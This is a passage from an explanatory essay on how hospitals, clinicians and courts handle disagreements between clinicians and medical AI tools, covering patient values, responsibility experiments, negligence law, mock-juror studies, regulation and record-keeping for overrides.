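*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends that hospitals record and analyze clinicians' overrides of the model, which may reveal patients' preferences, reasons to avoid a treatment or errors in the model. For the analysis to be useful, clinicians should record the reason for each override. If they often override warnings because a patient "looks well", the hospital can check how many of those patients later got worse. If they cite a patient's wishes, the hospital can check whether anyone asked the patient.

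### What to ask the patient

In an essay published by NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can choose treatment now, which risks incontinence and sexual problems, or regular monitoring. Parsons reports that fewer than 3 in 100 such men die of the cancer within 15 years with either option, although it spreads about twice as often with monitoring. One man cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer and chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, a more immediate threat to his life, and chooses monitoring. Even with accurate statistics, a model that recommended the same option to both men would give at least one of them poor advice.

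In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), Birch, Creel and colleagues argue that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic because patients differ in how they view false alarms and missed diagnoses. Software can avoid imposing a threshold by showing the probability along with any recommendation. Wynants and colleagues favor this when there is time for discussion, but accept that emergency staff may need a simple instruction.

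Few patients could state a threshold as a percentage. A clinician can instead ask how many unnecessary operations they would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 corresponds to a threshold of about 6%, an answer of nine to a threshold of 10%, and an answer of three to a threshold of 25%. Patients may find even this question hard, so the clinician should also describe what the operation and its complications would be like. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, a 2024 ethics paper, argues that a decision should fit the patient's values and that the patient should understand why it does.

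A clinician should not ask the patient to decide whether the clinician's or the model's reading of a scan is correct, as in "I think the risk is 5%, but the computer says 15%, so which do you believe?" The patient is the least able to judge, so the clinician should try to settle the question with another test, a colleague's opinion or the model's record on similar patients.

A disagreement about a patient's risk does not always need to be resolved. Suppose the clinician and the AI model disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 15%. A patient who would accept treatment only if the risk were above 25% would decline it at either estimate, and one whose threshold is 2% would accept it at either. The disagreement affects the decision only if the patient's threshold lies between the two estimates. If the clinician cannot resolve it, they can tell the patient that the risk is probably between 5%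 and 15% and explain what each choice would mean at both ends of that range.

Clinicians may hesitate to tell patients that they disagree with an AI. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, warn that disagreements between a radiologist and an AI could reduce patients' confidence in the radiologist. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) adds that patients who doubt a recommendation may delay care or seek a second opinion. Whatever the law requires, a clinician should still mention a disagreement that could change the patient's choice, and explain what they did to resolve it.

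Patients with severe sepsis are often too ill to discuss treatment. A relative may know whether the patient would accept weeks on a breathing machine for a small chance of recovery, so the clinician should ask about that, but not ask the relative to choose between fluids and a vasopressor.

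## Who is responsible when a clinician or a model is overruled

Whoever has the final say in a disagreement may have to explain the decision to the patient, the hospital or a court. Much of the dispute over who should decide arises because a clinician can give reasons and accept blame, which a model cannot do, but the model may be more likely to be right.

### Three standard answers

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, compare three answers from earlier writers: the clinician should defer to the model, the clinician should be free to overrule it, or a second clinician should give an opinion. They apply each answer to an invented case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding has sudden shortness of breath, and a CT scan shows a small clot in a minor lung artery. An imaginary AI system, PE-TER, recommends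 a full dose of blood thinner, while the physician, Dr. Parker, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

The best argument for deferring to the model is that it is more accurate. A clinician with no other way of telling who is right does best to follow it. But Dr. Parker has other information, because she can see that the patient is stable and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also object that researchers often exaggerate how far AI outperforms doctors, and that a clinician who defers may be unable to give the patient reasons for the treatment.

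The case for letting clinicians overrule the model is based on responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that has no capacity for ethical judgment. The American Medical Association and the World Health Organization both recommend that clinicians be able to override AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that these recommendations do not tell clinicians when to do so. They warn that overruling a reliable system can cause harm, and cite a 2015 roller coaster crash in England that happened after someone overrode a computerized safety system and that seriously injured five people. In the ear study, a closer example, clinicians were usually wrong when they rejected the AI's answer.

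Kempt and Nagel (2021) proposed requiring a second opinion from another physician whenever an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Two physicians can give each other reasons and share responsibility, which a physician cannot do with a model. One patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* called an AI's output "just data", like a blood test, and thought only another person could give a second opinion, though some other participants disagreed. Arbitration does correct some errors, as breast screening shows, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that a patient with a lung clot may not be able to wait for it, and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment.

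Kempt and Nagel also treat agreement as support for a diagnosis and ask physicians to justify themselves when a second opinion differs. Jongsma and Sand objected in a 2022 reply that agreement needs scrutiny too, because the physician and the model can both be wrong. That is true, but a hospital can check agreements less often than disagreements. If an accurate model and a competent physician judge independently, few of their agreed answers are wrong, but when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A second physician will usually correct more errors by focusing on disagreements, and could check a small random sample of agreements for shared mistakes.

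### Why one rule may not fit every disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues reject all three answers as general rules because disagreements have different sources. PE-TER may lack evidence that Dr. Parker gained by examining the patient. Both may take the earlier bleed into account but give it different weight, or their recommendations may reflect different values, such as whether a bleed would be worse than another clot. The model's role also matters. Software that checks eye images for diabetic damage can give an answer that stands alone, but most medical AI supplies one piece of evidence for the clinician to weigh with the rest.

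On this view, a disagreement is useful because it reveals uncertainty. It might lead Dr. Parker to repeat a test, reconsider how serious the clot is, or choose a short course of blood thinner, a compromise between the two original plans. Pozzi and colleagues do not count the short course as overruling PE-TER, because PE-TER's advice changed her decision.

This compromise, a short course, is the least convincing part of their argument. Like the partly accepted advice in the sepsis study, it is a different treatment that needs its own evidence. It still carries some risk of bleeding and may protect less well than full treatment.

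Pozzi and colleagues also advise against a standard procedure for every disagreement. But if a hospital decides nothing in advance, the clinician on duty decides, which in practice is the overruling approach. The hospital could accept their main point and still have a procedure, if staff begin by identifying what the disagreement is about and the procedure makes an exception for patients who cannot wait.

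### An experiment on responsibility

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested whether physicians diagnose differently depending on who they are told is responsible. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through an online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. After they excluded nine physicians who failed attention checks, each group had 24.

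The physicians worked through ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each, they gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the model's; otherwise, they went on to the next case.

The control group read nothing about responsibility. The other three groups read a statement about how much responsibility clinicians and the AI's developers each had. One group's statement gave clinicians full responsibility, and another's divided it equally. The third group, which Liu and Wu call dynamic, saw cues about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

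| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 4 points |

The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a gain or loss of 9 points. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians in the equal group may have left some of the checking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

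Liu and Wu attribute the dynamic group's better performance to the timing of the cues, but their design does not isolate timing. During each case, all three responsibility groups also saw a prompt worded for their group before they submitted a final answer, so the dynamic group may have done better because of what its prompt said. The article's text does not quote the prompts. If the dynamic prompt told physicians to recheck the findings, that instruction could have helped without any mention of responsibility.

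The text does not give GPT-5.2's own accuracy on the ten cases either, so readers cannot work out how much correct and incorrect advice each group accepted. The model may have been wrong fairly often. The equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses more than the control group, and initial accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. If nearly all the advice had been correct, the extra revisions should have raised the equal group's accuracy above the control group's. Unless the equal group's low accuracy was due to chance, its physicians probably adopted a good deal of wrong advice.

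There are other reasons for caution. The article describes simple randomization, which would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about once in a thousand tries, so the platform may have used another method to balance the groups. Liu and Wu filed their plan on a research website before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but told readers to assess claims of effectiveness carefully. The physicians also faced no real patients or lawsuits, and they might start to ignore the cues if they saw them every day.

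### How negligence law may treat a wrong decision

In England, a patient who claims negligence has to show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the harm. Showing that the clinician was wrong is not enough. Under a 1957 case, *Bolam*, a clinician meets the standard by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A 1997 case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

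*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for overruling a model that is more accurate than the average doctor. The model may not be more accurate than the doctor in question, and it may then be wrong in most of their disagreements.

The paper proposes that clinicians be expected to follow a model's advice, or explain why they did not, only if regulators have approved the tool and it suits the patient. A body such as NICE, which assesses treatments and technology for the NHS, must also have endorsed the tool, and the clinician must be able to understand in medical terms why it made the recommendation. A clinician who then rejects the advice needs a reason based on the patient or a known weakness of the tool, and general unease is not enough.

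Following wrong advice can also be negligent. In the paper's example, a clinician orders no further tests because an AI tool failed to flag a brain tumor. Relying on an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable, but not if the clinician ignored its stated limits or other signs of a tumor. A physician who accepted the ALS diagnosis in the Lahore case would have a similar problem, because the advice cited a test that was not in the file.

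| Decision | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting correct advice | The patient differed from those the tool was designed for | An endorsed tool gave a clear warning, and the clinician gave no reason for rejecting it |
| Accepting wrong advice | The clinician used an endorsed tool as intended, and other findings fitted its answer | Nobody had validated the tool for such patients, or an examination contradicted it |

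Even an indefensible decision may not lead to compensation. Suppose a clinician unreasonably ignores a correct warning, but earlier treatment would have prevented the harm in only 40% of such patients. A patient's claim would usually fail because the harm would probably have happened anyway.

Much of this framework is a proposal for how English courts should reason, and it does not cover language models such as GPT. Its condition that clinicians understand a recommendation may also protect patients less than it seems to, because written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing.

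The paper would also place more of the burden on the institutions that choose and approve AI. This seems fair, particularly when a hospital lets a model decide some cases alone, because no clinician has judged them. In a European survey of radiologists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

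### What mock jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 1,334 US adults took part.

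| What the AI did | Held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable for the lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The participants knew the AI had been right, which the radiologist could not have known at the time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an older warning from the radiologist Leonard Berlin that jurors rarely excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. If AI software flagged the abnormality, the patient's lawyer can also tell jurors that the radiologist had been alerted to it.

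AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. In the brain bleed case, AZmed reports that the share who held the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were wrong. This leniency is not obviously justified, because a flagged patient would still have a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

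A second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Penn State reports that *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026.

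The error and the harm were the same in both versions, so reading the scan twice only made the radiologist seem more careful. A hospital that adopts a clinician-first design may therefore reduce its legal risk without making patients safer, especially if its radiologists revise their first answers as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did.

All of these cases involved a missed abnormality, so the experiments do not show how jurors would judge a radiologist whose patient had unnecessary surgery because of a false alarm. A radiologist who read the results could conclude that it is safer to accept every flag, but this would mean accepting more false alarms. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, also note that participants in the first experiment received fewer details than real jurors would.

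### Judgments about treatment advice

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about treatment. The participants were members of the public in the United States and Germany, and German physicians, whose opinions matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

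| AI's advice and physician's response | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

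All three groups gave their lowest average rating to physicians who rejected the AI's advice to give a standard dose. These physicians departed from both the AI's advice and usual practice, so their low rating cannot be attributed to rejecting the AI alone. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, physicians had to depart from either its advice or usual practice, and their ratings were similar either way. An earlier US experiment with the same story, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found the same pattern in 2020.

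Tacconelli and colleagues call the two ratings for nonstandard advice statistically equivalent, but their test treated any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the US public, that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice. The 95% interval for the US public's difference, −0.14 to 0.41, rules out a 0.71-point penalty. For the German physicians, the interval is −0.20 to 0.75, so a sizable difference remains possible.

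These results weaken a common argument that fear of lawsuits gives doctors good reason to ignore unusual AI advice. They do not show that following such advice is legally safe, because participants rated a short story and never heard experts argue about the dose.

### What regulators require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if EU rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic AI. The article lets clinicians override AI but does not specify when they should, and it does not protect them from a negligence claim if they override correct advice. Recommendations from the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization are not laws and do not protect them either.

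The EU duties are also not yet in force for medical devices. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to either December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. The later date appears to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. To qualify, software must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on it. This condition depends on clinicians being able to judge a recommendation once they see the reasons for it, and the experiments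 on explanations give some cause to doubt that they can.

### What to record about a disagreement

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that courts could look more favorably on a patient's evidence if the hospital had a duty to keep an AI's output, or a record of how the clinician weighed it, and failed to do so. The paper describes an English case, *Keefe*, in which the court looked more favorably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to take required noise measurements.

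For Dr. Parker's patient, a useful record might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The clinician's initial judgment, with the time and confidence | No drug and close monitoring, 2:05 p.m., fairly confident |
| The model's original answer, with the time and software version | Full-dose blood thinner, 2:06 p.m., version 3.1 |
| What information each had | Both had the scan and medical record, but only Dr. Parker had examined the patient |
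| What they disagreed about | Whether treating this clot is worth the risk of bleeding |
| The final decision, who made it and why | Dr. Parker chose monitoring because of the earlier bleed and the patient's stable condition |
| Any further test or opinion | Ultrasound of the legs found no other clots |
| What the patient heard and preferred | Dr. Parker explained both options, and the patient preferred to avoid the drug |
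| When to reconsider, and what happened later | Repeat scan in a week, or sooner if breathing gets worse |

The software can fill in the times, the version and the model's answer, so the clinician has to write only a few sentences. "Clinical judgment" is not a useful reason for overriding a model because nobody can check it later. "Earlier gut bleed, which may not have been in the model's input" is better because a colleague can check whether the model had that information.

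The AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. That is too short to learn who was right in many disagreements. More than half of the cancers that arbitrators dismissed in the NHS study were found about three years later, so a screening program would have to keep its records at least that long.

Permanent records can also make clinicians more defensive. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings on the images permanently, and describes false alarms as stressful. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm may worry that a lawyer will find the AI's mark years later and present it as a missed warning. A short note beside the mark, such as "old scar, unchanged since last year's scan", would show that the radiologist considered it and why they dismissed it.
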